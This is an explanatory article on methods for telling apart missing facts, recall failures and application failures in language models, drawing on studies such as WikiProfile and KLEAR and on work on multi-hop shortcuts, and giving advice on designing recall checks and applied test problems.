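# Telling recall failures from application failures in language models

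## Missing facts, recall failures and application failures

A large language model can often state a fact when asked for it and still get wrong a problem that depends on it. The model may not reliably hold the fact, it may hold the fact but fail to recall it while working on the problem, or it may recall the fact but reason badly from it. The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, so researchers tell the causes apart by asking for the same fact in several ways and comparing the results.

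"At what temperature does ethanol boil at sea level?" is a *direct question*, meaning a question whose answer is the fact itself, in this case about 78 °C. "Some ethanol at 20 °C warms by 2 degrees a minute. After how many minutes does it boil?" is an *applied problem*, because solving it requires the boiling point but the boiling point is not the answer. The ethanol must warm by 58 degrees, which takes 29 minutes.

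Suppose the model answers 40. Forty minutes of warming at that rate takes the liquid from 20 °C to 100 °C, the boiling point of water. The arithmetic is fine, and the model probably used the figure for the wrong liquid. An answer of 39 suggests something else: 78 divided by 2, which is the right boiling point with the starting temperature left out. (An answer of 50 would point to both mistakes at once.)

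These are guesses from a single number, but the tester can check them. Before setting the problem, the tester asks the direct question several times to confirm that the model can state the fact (the *recall check*). If the model gives 78 every time and then answers the problem with 40, it had the figure and did not use it. The tester can then write "ethanol boils at about 78 °C" into the problem (the *fact-supplied condition*) or tell the model to state the boiling point before solving it (the *fact-stated-first condition*). Either change should turn the 40 into 29 but do little for the 39, because there the model already had the right figure and made its mistake afterwards. If the model writes out its working, the tester can also check whether it used 100 or left out the subtraction.

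### The four failures

A *missing fact* is one that the model fails to produce in every test tried, including a prompt that uses the wording in which the fact probably appeared in the training data. For ethanol, that prompt might be an encyclopedia entry cut off just before the number.

In a *direct recall failure*, the model passes some test of that kind for holding the fact but cannot state the fact when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but fail to answer which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

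In an *in-problem recall failure*, the model can state the fact when asked but does not recall it while solving the applied problem, as when it passes the recall check but answers 40. In an *application failure*, the fact is in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning, but the model uses it wrongly or not at all, as when it answers 39.

In a clean case, the four failures give these results for ethanol:

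| Failure | Completing the encyclopedia entry | Direct question | Applied problem | Applied problem, fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Direct recall failure | right | wrong | usually wrong | right |
| In-problem recall failure | right | right | wrong (40) | right (29) |
| Application failure | right | right | wrong (39) | wrong (39) |

In real cases, one answer can contain two failures. A model that answers 50 would change its answer to 39 once the tester supplies the boiling point, but 39 is also wrong.

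Researchers also classify these errors differently. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean-language tests, divides errors mainly into knowledge failures and application failures. It counts an error as a knowledge failure when the model never engages the specific knowledge that the question requires. But if the model could have stated that knowledge on request, the error is an in-problem recall failure, and more knowledge would not have prevented it. Of the 5,808 wrong answers the study examined, 395 were wrong mainly because the model never engaged the required knowledge. In another 2,425, the model misstated a fact or value, which could be any of the first three failures in the table, and only a separate recall check would show which.

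### Why one accuracy score cannot separate them

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. An accuracy score reflects only the table's column for the applied problem, which reads "wrong" in nearly every row.

Models can get similar scores on two sets of questions but fail for different reasons, as Kim and colleagues' data show. They took 7,340 multiple-choice questions from three existing Korean benchmarks and had another model, GPT-5.4, label each by how much application it demands. Three Korean models averaged 74.5% correct on questions that need only recall, and 75.1% on questions where the model must also judge whether a case meets the condition of a rule. On the recall-only questions, 69.8% of the errors were knowledge failures and 21.1% were application failures, compared with 40.5% and 41.9% on the others. (The rest were mostly invalid outputs and defective questions.)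 The exact shares deserve some caution because GPT-5.4 also sorted the errors, and the two groups of questions differ in subject matter too, but the difference in the mix of errors is large.

The benchmarks make the problem worse. Recall alone was enough to answer 61.1% of their questions, so a good overall score is mostly evidence about recall.

### Weights, prompts and repeated answers

A model can draw on facts in its *weights* or its *prompt*. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use it. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. The prompt is the text that the model receives along with the question. Supplying a fact in the prompt is a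 useful test because the model doesn't need to recall it. But Augenstein notes that models often ignore information in the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training. For example, a model whose weights hold a wrong boiling point for ethanol might still use it when the prompt gives the right one.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether facts are in a model's memory or in its prompt. The researchers asked questions that chain facts together, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which takes two facts, or two *hops*. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. To test memory, the researchers kept only chains whose every fact the model had answered correctly on its own. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families got 37–64% of these two-hop questions right. For comparison, the researchers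 put the facts in the prompt under invented names, so that memory could not help, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. All three models then got 100%. So a model can pass a recall check on each fact and still do far worse with those facts than it would if they were in the prompt. This shortfall is related to what researchers call the compositionality gap.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time, giving 78 on one run and 100 on the next. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws from the likelier ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore collected eight answers to each question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, drew up to 100 answers and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. A majority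 rule measures whether the model gives the fact dependably, while pass@k measures whether it can produce the fact at all. A model can therefore do well on pass@k while being wrong most of the time.

In the ethanol case, a model that answers 78 in five out of eight runs passes a majority rule. If it then answers 40 to the applied problem, the problem may not have caused the error, because the model might also have answered 100 to the direct question on that run. To claim an in-problem recall failure, a tester needs a model that gets the direct question right nearly every time, or enough runs of both questions to compare the error rates.

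### Written reasoning

*Written reasoning* is text that a model generates before its final answer. A tester can ask for it in the prompt ("work through this step by step"), and many recent models produce it by themselves in a built-in thinking mode. For the ethanol problem, a model might write "ethanol boils at 78 °C, 78 minus 20 is 58, 58 divided by 2 is 29." Each new piece of text depends on everything before it, including the model's own words, so once the model has written "78 °C", it can use the figure much as if the tester had put it in the prompt.

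Some models let the tester switch thinking mode on or off. The weights stay the same, so a difference in the answers comes from the mode and not from what the model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on short factual questions. Thinking mode helped all three models, even though most of the questions have no steps to work through, and questions labeled as complex gained no more from it than simple ones did.

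Part of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and accuracy on one of their two question sets rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%. They attribute this to the extra computation that longer text involves. But most of the full gain from reasoning seems to come from related facts that the model writes down while reasoning. When the researchers extracted those facts and gave them to the model with reasoning off, it recovered most of the improvement.

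These results show that written reasoning can help a model recall facts as well as apply them. An error that disappears when the tester switches reasoning on could therefore have been either a recall failure or an application failure.

### Why the difference matters

The repair for a missing fact is more training data that contains it, or a larger model. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall failures instead need work after the main phase of training, to improve the model's access to facts it already holds. On their test, recall failures were more common than missing facts in the strongest models. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the facts in something like their original wording, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. An in-problem recall failure is also a problem of access, but the model has to bring up a fact that nobody has asked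 for. Adding chemistry textbooks to the training data probably wouldn't help a model that already answers 78 every time.

Application failures need better reasoning, and supplying facts does not fully fix them. When Kim and colleagues put the relevant knowledge into the prompt, all eight models they tested still made errors on problems that required deciding which of two or more competing rules applied.

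These failures also matter when judging whether a model can be said to believe something. If a model states a fact when asked, but the fact never affects its other answers, the statement is weak evidence of belief. However, a single failure to use the fact does not show that the model lacks the belief.

An experiment in *Believe It or Not* illustrates the case for testing whether a model uses a claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, and then set tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. They reasoned that a model that believed the claim would apply it as well as repeat it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) also include use among four requirements for a belief-like state inside a model, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. They hold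 that a model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

People, however, often fail to use things they know. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask for an English word that ends in "mt". A reader who can spell "dreamt" may still need a while to think of it, because the information is not readily accessible for that purpose. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a driver, Ben, who reads that a bridge is closed but heads for it the next morning anyway, and again the day after. In Schwitzgebel's view, neither "he believes it is closed" nor "he doesn't" is quite right, and a careful description has to set out what Ben does in which circumstances. The same kind of description suits a model that answers 78 to the direct question and 40 to the problem.

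### The order of the tests

The tester checks recall first, because otherwise a wrong answer to the applied problem could simply be due to a missing fact. The tester then gives the model the applied problem and scores the answer. The *conditional failure rate* is the share of applied problems that the model gets wrong among those whose facts passed the recall check. It includes both application failures and cases where the model passed the recall check but failed to recall the fact while solving the problem. To separate the two, the tester supplies the fact in the prompt or has the model state it first, and sees which errors go away. The tester reads the model's written reasoning last, with some idea by then of whether to look for a wrong boiling point or a missing subtraction.

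## Checking that the model has the fact

The recall check determines which facts a tester can use in the rest of the diagnosis. Without it, a tester can easily mistake a missing fact for an application failure.

*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on the facts associated with tasks they had failed at the level of application. The models recalled all of those facts in 13.3% of cases. In 29.1%, they could neither recall the facts nor recognize them. Without this check, a tester who blamed all these errors on bad application would probably have been wrong about many of them.

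To run the check, a tester has to choose between free answers and multiple choice, pick the wording and direction of the question, decide how many answers to collect and how many must be right, and decide whether to allow written reasoning. Calderon and colleagues tried most of these options on the same set of facts, so their study shows the drawbacks of each.

### How WikiProfile tests a fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most models have probably trained on. Each fact links two things mentioned in an article. A *forward question* gives the one the article mentions first and asks for the other, and a *reverse question* does the opposite. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money mentions the band before Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped form it, so the forward question gives the band and asks for the bassist.

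Each fact comes with ten tasks:

- Two tasks resemble the model's training. In one, the model continues the article from just before the words "Bobby Paterson". In the other, it reads the same text and then answers a question about the bassist's name.
- Four are plain questions without the article: one forward and one reverse question in the article's wording, and one of each in everyday wording.
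- Four are multiple-choice versions of the plain questions.

Another model graded the eight answers to each task. The grade for a task is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect).

Answers that are only partly right, or that don't attempt the question, don't count toward g. With three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four that don't count, g is 3/4, or 0.75. The model passes a task if g is above 0.5.

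A fact counts as *encoded*, meaning stored in the model's weights, if the model passes at least one of the two training-like tasks. It counts as *known* if the model passes all four plain questions. The researchers reason that reproducing a fact in any one context is enough to show that it is stored, but that knowing it should not depend on the wording or direction of the question.

But the rules also create some of the gap between the two figures. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time, but all of four tasks only 66% of the time. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both forward questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. So it failed to recall about a third of its encoded facts under the study's rule, which requires all four, and about a sixth if only forward questions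 count.

### The five profiles

Calderon and colleagues ran the plain questions both with and without written reasoning, but ran the training-like tasks only without it, so that the model could not work out the answer in writing. Combining the results gives five *knowledge profiles*. The table shows how the facts divided among the profiles for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Training-like tasks | Four plain questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
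|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | fail | fail | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | pass | fail even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with thinking | pass | pass only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | pass | pass without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Inference without encoding | fail | pass only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

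In an encoding failure, the model doesn't have the fact. In both "recall failure" and "recall with thinking", the model has the fact but can't recall it when it must answer immediately. Written reasoning fixes this only in "recall with thinking". In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the training-like tasks may have failed to detect a fact it has.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded nearly all the facts, and written reasoning cut the share they failed to recall from more than a quarter to 11–12%. Between the two Gemma models, which differ mainly in size, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model could not reliably state many of the facts it had gained.

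Rare facts are especially hard to recall. The researchers compared facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A tester therefore can't assume that a strong model will state an obscure fact just because the fact is on Wikipedia.

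### Does completing the article show that the fact is stored?

The training-like tasks give the model a median of about 100 words of text. The model might guess the missing name or date from that text without having stored the fact.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model screen out candidate facts whose answers were ambiguous or easy to guess. Only 36% of the candidates passed. But deciding what is easy to guess requires judgment. One example that the screening instructions treat as hard enough to use describes an old stadium in Athens that, after its refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". A model that knows where the first modern Olympics took place could probably fill in the blank without having stored anything about the stadium.

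The results limit how much guessing could matter. Gemma 3 1B passed a training-like task for only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess most answers from the text, though a stronger model is probably better at guessing. Gemini 3 Pro answered all four plain questions, which don't include the article, for 87% of the facts, with or without written reasoning. Only the 10.9% of facts in the "recall failure" row depend on the training-like tasks alone for evidence of storage. Even if every one of those were a lucky guess, the model would still have stored most of the facts. But the study's claim that the model's remaining errors are mostly recall failures would be wrong, because those errors would be missing facts.

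*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can complete text removed from its training data. The researchers found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of the passages it completed had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When the researchers also removed passages that partly overlapped with the deleted ones, the figure fell to about 1%.

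Near-duplicates are harmless in a recall check, because a model that learned the fact from another copy of the article still has the fact. Predictable text is a problem because the model can guess the answer without having the fact. A tester can measure how often this happens by giving the model similar passages about invented people or about events after its training ended, where any correct answers are guesses.

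### Free answer or multiple choice

Guessing matters most in multiple-choice checks. Suppose a model has learned 60% of the facts and each question has four options. The model guesses on the other 40% and gets a quarter of those right, so 10% of all facts pass by chance. In total 70% pass, and one in seven of those passes is a lucky guess.

These false passes can inflate the conditional failure rate measured in the next stage. If the model gets every applied problem about those facts wrong, the rate will be at least 14%, even if the model correctly applies every fact it knows.

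Poorly chosen wrong options make this worse. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote documents about invented events and tested models on the details. Before any training on these documents, Llama-3.1-8B got 31–32% of the four-option questions right, when blind guessing would give 25%. Some of the wrong options were absurd, such as "tie" and "Western and Eastern" for a question about who had discovered a phenomenon. With a 31% guessing rate, the false passes in the example above rise to about one in six.

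Training on the documents raised the model's score to 45.3% on the events they described, and to 43.4% on other invented events it had never read about. It had apparently learned what answers in this fictional collection tend to look like. The guessing rate can therefore differ from one divided by the number of options, so it is safest to measure it.

Repeating the question helps only against some kinds of guessing. A model that picks at random each time has less than a 3% chance of getting at least five of eight right. But if one option looks more plausible to the model, it will pick that option every time, and eight answers provide no more evidence than one. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, which controls for a preference for a position, such as option A, but not for a preference for a plausible name.

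Free answers are harder to guess, but a model can still get them right without knowing the fact. For example, a model that gives "100 °C" as the boiling point of every liquid will pass a recall check on water. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. Another count found 365 facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized them. GPT-2 XL is old and weak, so the shares may be very different for today's models, but any model can use the same shortcuts.

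The two formats also measure different abilities. Choosing the right answer from a list is *recognition*, while a free answer requires the model to generate the fact. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, models that failed to recall something still passed the matching recognition test 37.8% of the time. With four options, guessing alone would give 25%, so the true overlap may be small. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), one model's score on free-answer trivia questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0% after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower subject), while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. Those benchmarks cover different facts from the trivia questions, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the model could still recognize the answers it had stopped giving.

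An intermediate option is to give the model the start of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token (a word or part of a word), and the model produces the rest. As a control, the paper also tries wrong first tokens that begin answers of the same type and were as likely as the correct one beforehand. The comparison helps separate a fact that needed a cue from a guess that the cue made easier.

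A free-answer question is better for the recall check. An applied problem normally doesn't list possible boiling points for ethanol, so the model has to produce the figure itself. Recognition questions are more useful afterwards, for investigating facts the model failed to recall.

### Forward and reverse questions

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In one of its experiments, the models assigned the reversed statements no higher likelihood than a random baseline. Twelve of the 13 models in the WikiProfile study also did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones.

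On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions and that the difficulty is in recall.

A model can answer a reverse multiple-choice question by working forward. If it is asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, and "Love and Money" is one of the options, it can recall who played bass in Love and Money and see that the name matches. It doesn't have to recall the band from the bassist's name alone, so correct answers are fairly weak evidence that the model has stored the reverse link.

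Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The methods worked only when training explicitly required the model to predict the first item in a pair as well as the second. Measurements inside the models were consistent with a separate entry for each direction and gave little sign of a single shared fact. If large commercial models work the same way, some failures on reverse questions may come from missing facts after all, and the model would need to see the fact stated in the other order.

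A tester can usually avoid this dispute by checking recall in the direction the applied problem requires. The warming problem gives ethanol as the liquid and requires 78 °C, so the tester should ask for ethanol's boiling point. If a problem gives a boiling point and requires the name of the liquid, the tester should check the reverse direction by asking which liquid boils at that temperature. Requiring the model to pass both checks for every problem would exclude many facts that it can use.

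### Phrasings, samples and the pass threshold

In WikiProfile, none of the 104 statistical comparisons between the article's wording and everyday wording showed a significant difference in overall pass rates. But a model could pass 80% of the facts with each wording without passing the same 80%, so a second phrasing is still worth including. It also exposes some guesses, because a model with no stored answer may change its guess when the wording changes. It won't expose guesses based on a Swedish-sounding name, since the name appears in every version.

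One wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) argues that even when a model's most likely answer is wrong, the right one may still be among its unlikely answers. In its experiments, rewarding models for their own rare correct answers made them state those facts more reliably without teaching them anything new.

Calderon and colleagues chose eight answers because their overall results were stable at that number. When they repeatedly drew eight answers per question from their data, the share of facts that passed varied by less than 1 percentage point. But that share is an average over 2,150 facts, and the check on any single fact is much noisier. A model that gives the right answer only 70% of the time will get at least five out of eight right, and so pass, in about 81% of checks.

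A stricter threshold fixes this but excludes some usable facts. If all eight answers must be right, the 70% model passes only 6% of the time, but a model that is right 95% of the time also fails a third of its checks. For WikiProfile, the researchers tried thresholds up to 0.99, which in practice requires every graded answer to be correct. The strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up an even larger share of their errors. The 0.5 threshold suits a survey of what models know but is too lenient for showing that an applied problem caused an error.

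Grading is a smaller source of error. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the study's main grader on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Most disagreements involved answers the main grader marked as partly right or impossible to grade. For numerical facts, the tester should decide in advance how much rounding to allow, and whether 173 °F counts as a correct answer for ethanol's boiling point.

### Written reasoning on or off

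In models trained to reason before answering, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded. It also helped more where recall was weaker. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. GPT-5's rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on forward ones.

Simply prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step had a different effect. The models became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight tries, but less likely to be right nearly every time. Reasoning can therefore make a fact easier to recall but make recall less consistent, which is another reason to collect several answers.

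The recall check should let the model reason before answering only if the applied problem does. If only the check allows reasoning, the model may pass it and then fail the problem because it can't state the fact without reasoning first. If only the problem allows reasoning, the check excludes facts that the model could have used. Where the budget allows, the tester can run the check both ways and record which facts need reasoning. Running all ten WikiProfile tasks on a leading model costs about $500, and much less without the multiple-choice versions.

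### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Some facts may be detectable inside a model even though it never states them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any method based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average in relative terms. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is closer to recognition than to recall, because the researchers had to supply the answer. Still, a fact that appears to be missing on every prompt-based test may have left some trace in the weights.

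### A recommended check

For a diagnosis that goes on to applied problems, these steps are a reasonable default:

1. Write two phrasings of the direct question, in the direction that the applied problem needs.
2. Collect eight free answers to each phrasing, every one in a new conversation, with the same model settings as the applied problem.
3. Replace any answer that the grader cannot mark as right or wrong. Pass the fact if at most one of the 16 answers is wrong.
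4. Measure guessing with similar questions about invented subjects, or about real ones with different answers. If the model also gives 78 °C for acetone, which boils at about 56 °C, its answer for ethanol proves little.
5. Set aside the facts that fail. Completing the source text can then help separate missing facts from direct recall failures.

If answers are independent and equally reliable for both phrasings, a model that is right 95% of the time passes step 3 in about 81% of checks, and one that is right 70% of the time passes in about 3%. Guessing also causes fewer false passes than in a multiple-choice check. If the model knows 60% of the facts and passes 5% of the others by guessing, about one pass in 30 is a guess.

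The tester should publish the exact questions, the model version and settings, the number of answers, the pass rule, the results of the guessing control, and how many facts were tested, passed and dropped. A minimal report might read: "We tested 600 facts with written reasoning turned off. The model gave eight free-form answers to each of two forward phrasings per fact, and a fact passed if at most one of its 16 answers was wrong. Of the 600 facts, 412 passed, 179 failed and 9 were dropped as ungradable. We also asked 100 questions about invented subjects, and on 4 of them the model gave the expected guess often enough to pass under the same rule."

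## Writing problems that need the fact

Once a fact has passed the recall check, the tester writes an applied problem that depends on it. A sound problem meets four conditions:

- It needs the checked fact, and no other fact that the tester has not checked.
- Its wording neither states the fact nor hints at it.
- A model cannot reach the right answer by a shortcut that avoids the fact.
- Different errors lead to different wrong answers.

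The ethanol problem needs only the boiling point and some arithmetic, because it gives the rate of warming. If it gave the heater's power and the mass of the ethanol instead, the model would also need ethanol's heat capacity, and a wrong answer could come from either fact. Adding that the ethanol boils "well before water would" would help the model avoid the mistake the tester wants to detect.

The numbers in the problem determine whether the tester can tell errors apart. With the original start at 20 °C, using water's boiling point gives 40 and leaving out the subtraction gives 39, but with a start at 22 °C, both errors give 39. With a start at 0 °C, a model that leaves out the subtraction still gets the right answer. A start at 50 °C works better than any of these because the right answer is 14, using water's boiling point gives 25, leaving out the subtraction gives 39, and making both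 mistakes gives 50. Working out these answers before the test takes about a minute and saves the tester a lot of guessing.

### Shortcuts in multi-step questions

Shortcuts are harder to spot, especially in questions that seem to require several facts. HotpotQA, a large set of questions from 2018, gives the model ten Wikipedia paragraphs and is supposed to make it combine two of them. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The model is supposed to learn from the paragraph on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the bonobo's old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without using the paragraph on the reserve.

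*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested how common this was, using a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine them. The model scored 67 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the right answer, while the best models then scored about 70. The researchers also examined 100 questions of the same type as the bonobo one and judged that only 27 required more than one step. In 35, the other paragraphs were too different from the right one to be mistaken for it. In 26, part of the question was redundant. Another 8 had only one step to begin with, and the remaining 4 had faulty answers. Choosing more confusing paragraphs cut the model's score to 47, but retraining it on similar paragraphs raised the score to 60.

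Newer models can still bypass the intended steps. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, removed one supposedly necessary piece of evidence and asked again. Three 2026 models then failed on only 16.6% of questions from HotpotQA and 27.4% from MuSiQue, a later set whose designers had tried to prevent shortcuts. Some of these models may have remembered the answers, since the questions are about real people and places.

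The researchers then rewrote 790 of the MuSiQue questions with invented names and added a complete competing path for each step. In their example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are now in different museums. A model that confuses "son" with "nephew" will name the wrong museum. The models failed 94.4% of the time when evidence was removed from these questions. When they answered wrongly with all the evidence present, 64–70% of their answers matched the end of one of the competing paths, so a wrong answer usually pointed to a particular mistake. Edits like these can also introduce new cues, and *ChainCheck* (2026) measures whether the edit itself becomes a shortcut.

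Those tests put the evidence in the prompt, where a tester can delete it. A fact in a model's weights is hard to delete, but a tester can delete part of the question instead. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also guess the United States because that is a common answer, or because Johansson is American.

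To catch guesses based on common answers, the researchers replaced "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person" and checked whether the model still gave the right country. They adapted this test from *Hopping Too Late* (2024). To limit direct associations, such as the one between Johansson and the United States, they kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. In an earlier dataset, Compositional Celebrities, 85.3% of the questions would have failed a similar check. Models may not have relied on direct associations in all those cases, but when the researchers built a comparison set without their precautions, the models' average success rate was about three times higher.

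The same test works on the boiling problem. If the liquid were water, a model asked about "some liquid" would probably still give the right answer, 40, so water is a poor choice. Yang and colleagues dropped a guessable question only when the model had also answered the full version correctly. A tester measuring a conditional failure rate should drop every guessable question, because dropping only the successes inflates the rate.

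### Keeping the knowledge the same

Even without shortcuts, one set of problems may be harder than another both because its facts are more obscure and because they are more difficult to apply. Kim and colleagues designed KLEAR to vary how difficult the facts are to apply while holding their obscurity fixed. They distinguish four levels of application demand, and their examples for A1 to A3 all use the rule that an employer must give a worker 30 days' notice of dismissal.

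| Level | What the solver must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recall a fact that is itself the answer | How many justices sit on the Constitutional Court of Korea? |
| A1 | Apply a rule to a case that plainly matches it | An employer dismisses a worker on the spot without notice. Did the employer break the law? |
| A2 | Judge whether the case meets the rule's condition | An employer tells a worker not to come in "from a month from now". Does this meet the notice requirement? |
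| A3 | Decide which of two or more competing rules governs the case | A worker's serious misconduct may justify immediate dismissal. Does the notice rule apply, or the exception? |

A0 questions are direct, and questions at the other three levels are applied problems. (A month can be shorter than 30 days, so a finished version of the A2 example would need dates.) The levels are not always easy to tell apart, and two people who independently labeled 60 questions chose the same level for only 56.7% of them.

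Each KLEAR question starts from an A1 or A2 question in an existing Korean benchmark. GPT-5.5 first writes out what a solver needs to know, in what the researchers call an *anchor bundle*. It has three parts:

- The *knowledge units* are the rules, definitions and facts behind the question, including those behind its wrong options. A typical bundle has eight.
- The *relations* describe how the units interact, such as which is the general rule and which is the exception.
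- The *scope note* lists knowledge that new questions must not require.

GPT-5.5 then writes new questions that need only this knowledge but make it harder to apply. One original question is about recovering accelerants, the fuels that arsonists use, from fire debris. The task is to name the method in which charcoal hangs in the air above the debris in a sealed container. The answer is adsorption, in which fuel vapor sticks to the surface of the charcoal.

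The A2 version mentions only "small black carbonaceous granules" in a metal mesh, so the solver has to infer that they capture the vapor. The A3 version names activated carbon but adds details that suggest other methods. A hot water bath and droplets under the lid suggest steam distillation, and putting the carbon into a solvent suggests solvent extraction. The position of the carbon suggests the headspace method, which analyzes the air above the debris directly. All three methods are among the options, so a wrong choice shows which detail probably misled the model.

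For A3 questions, Kim and colleagues also require a "decisiveness check", which tests whether choosing the competing rule would lead to a different option. If both rules led to the same answer, a model could choose the wrong rule and still answer correctly, and the tester would not detect the mistake.

To test whether the bundle helps, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write 108 questions with it and 108 without it, from the same originals, and told it both times to keep the knowledge the same. Outside knowledge was required by 20.4% of the questions written without the bundle and 1.9% of those written with it. The comparison somewhat favors the bundle, because the auditor used it to define "outside" for both groups, although GPT-5.5 was not given the bundle when writing the second group. The bundle made no significant difference to shortcuts, which affected 25.9% of the questions written with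 it and 30.6% of those written without it.

Before writing a problem, a tester can use the idea on a small scale by listing every fact the problem needs. The tester can then run the recall check on each of those facts.

### Auditing and screening the problems

GPT-5.5 wrote 1,964 candidate problems from 243 original questions and audited them against 11 criteria, such as having exactly one correct answer and not paraphrasing the knowledge being tested. Only 31.9% met all 11 at first. The most common faults were shortcuts (33.5% of candidates) and giving away the knowledge (27.5%). GPT-5.5 was explicitly told to avoid both, so a tester who asks a model to write applied problems should expect to reject many of them.

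A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then tried each candidate, and the researchers treated any it answered correctly as too easy. GPT-5.5 got one chance to revise each candidate that failed the audit or this screen, and 623 candidates eventually passed both. Human annotators checked only 301 of these, partly because of limits on time and money. They accepted 252 as written and another 35 after revision. The resulting 287 questions are 14.6% of all the candidates, but annotators did not check 322 of those that passed the automated stage.

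The human check caught faults that the auditor had missed. One question was about which authority manages a road sign in a county that had moved from a province to a metropolitan city. Two of the four options named the old province, and the question included the fact that the province's name was out of date, so a reader could eliminate both without knowing any traffic law.

The screen by GPT-5-nano is the weakest part of this process. It rejects every problem the model answers correctly, whether the model used a shortcut, guessed, or recalled and applied the rule as intended. It also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that solves such a question properly is marked wrong. Still, few of the final answer keys seem to conflict with the bundles. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol received both the knowledge and the relations, they agreed with the key on 95.5%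 and 97.9% of questions, respectively.

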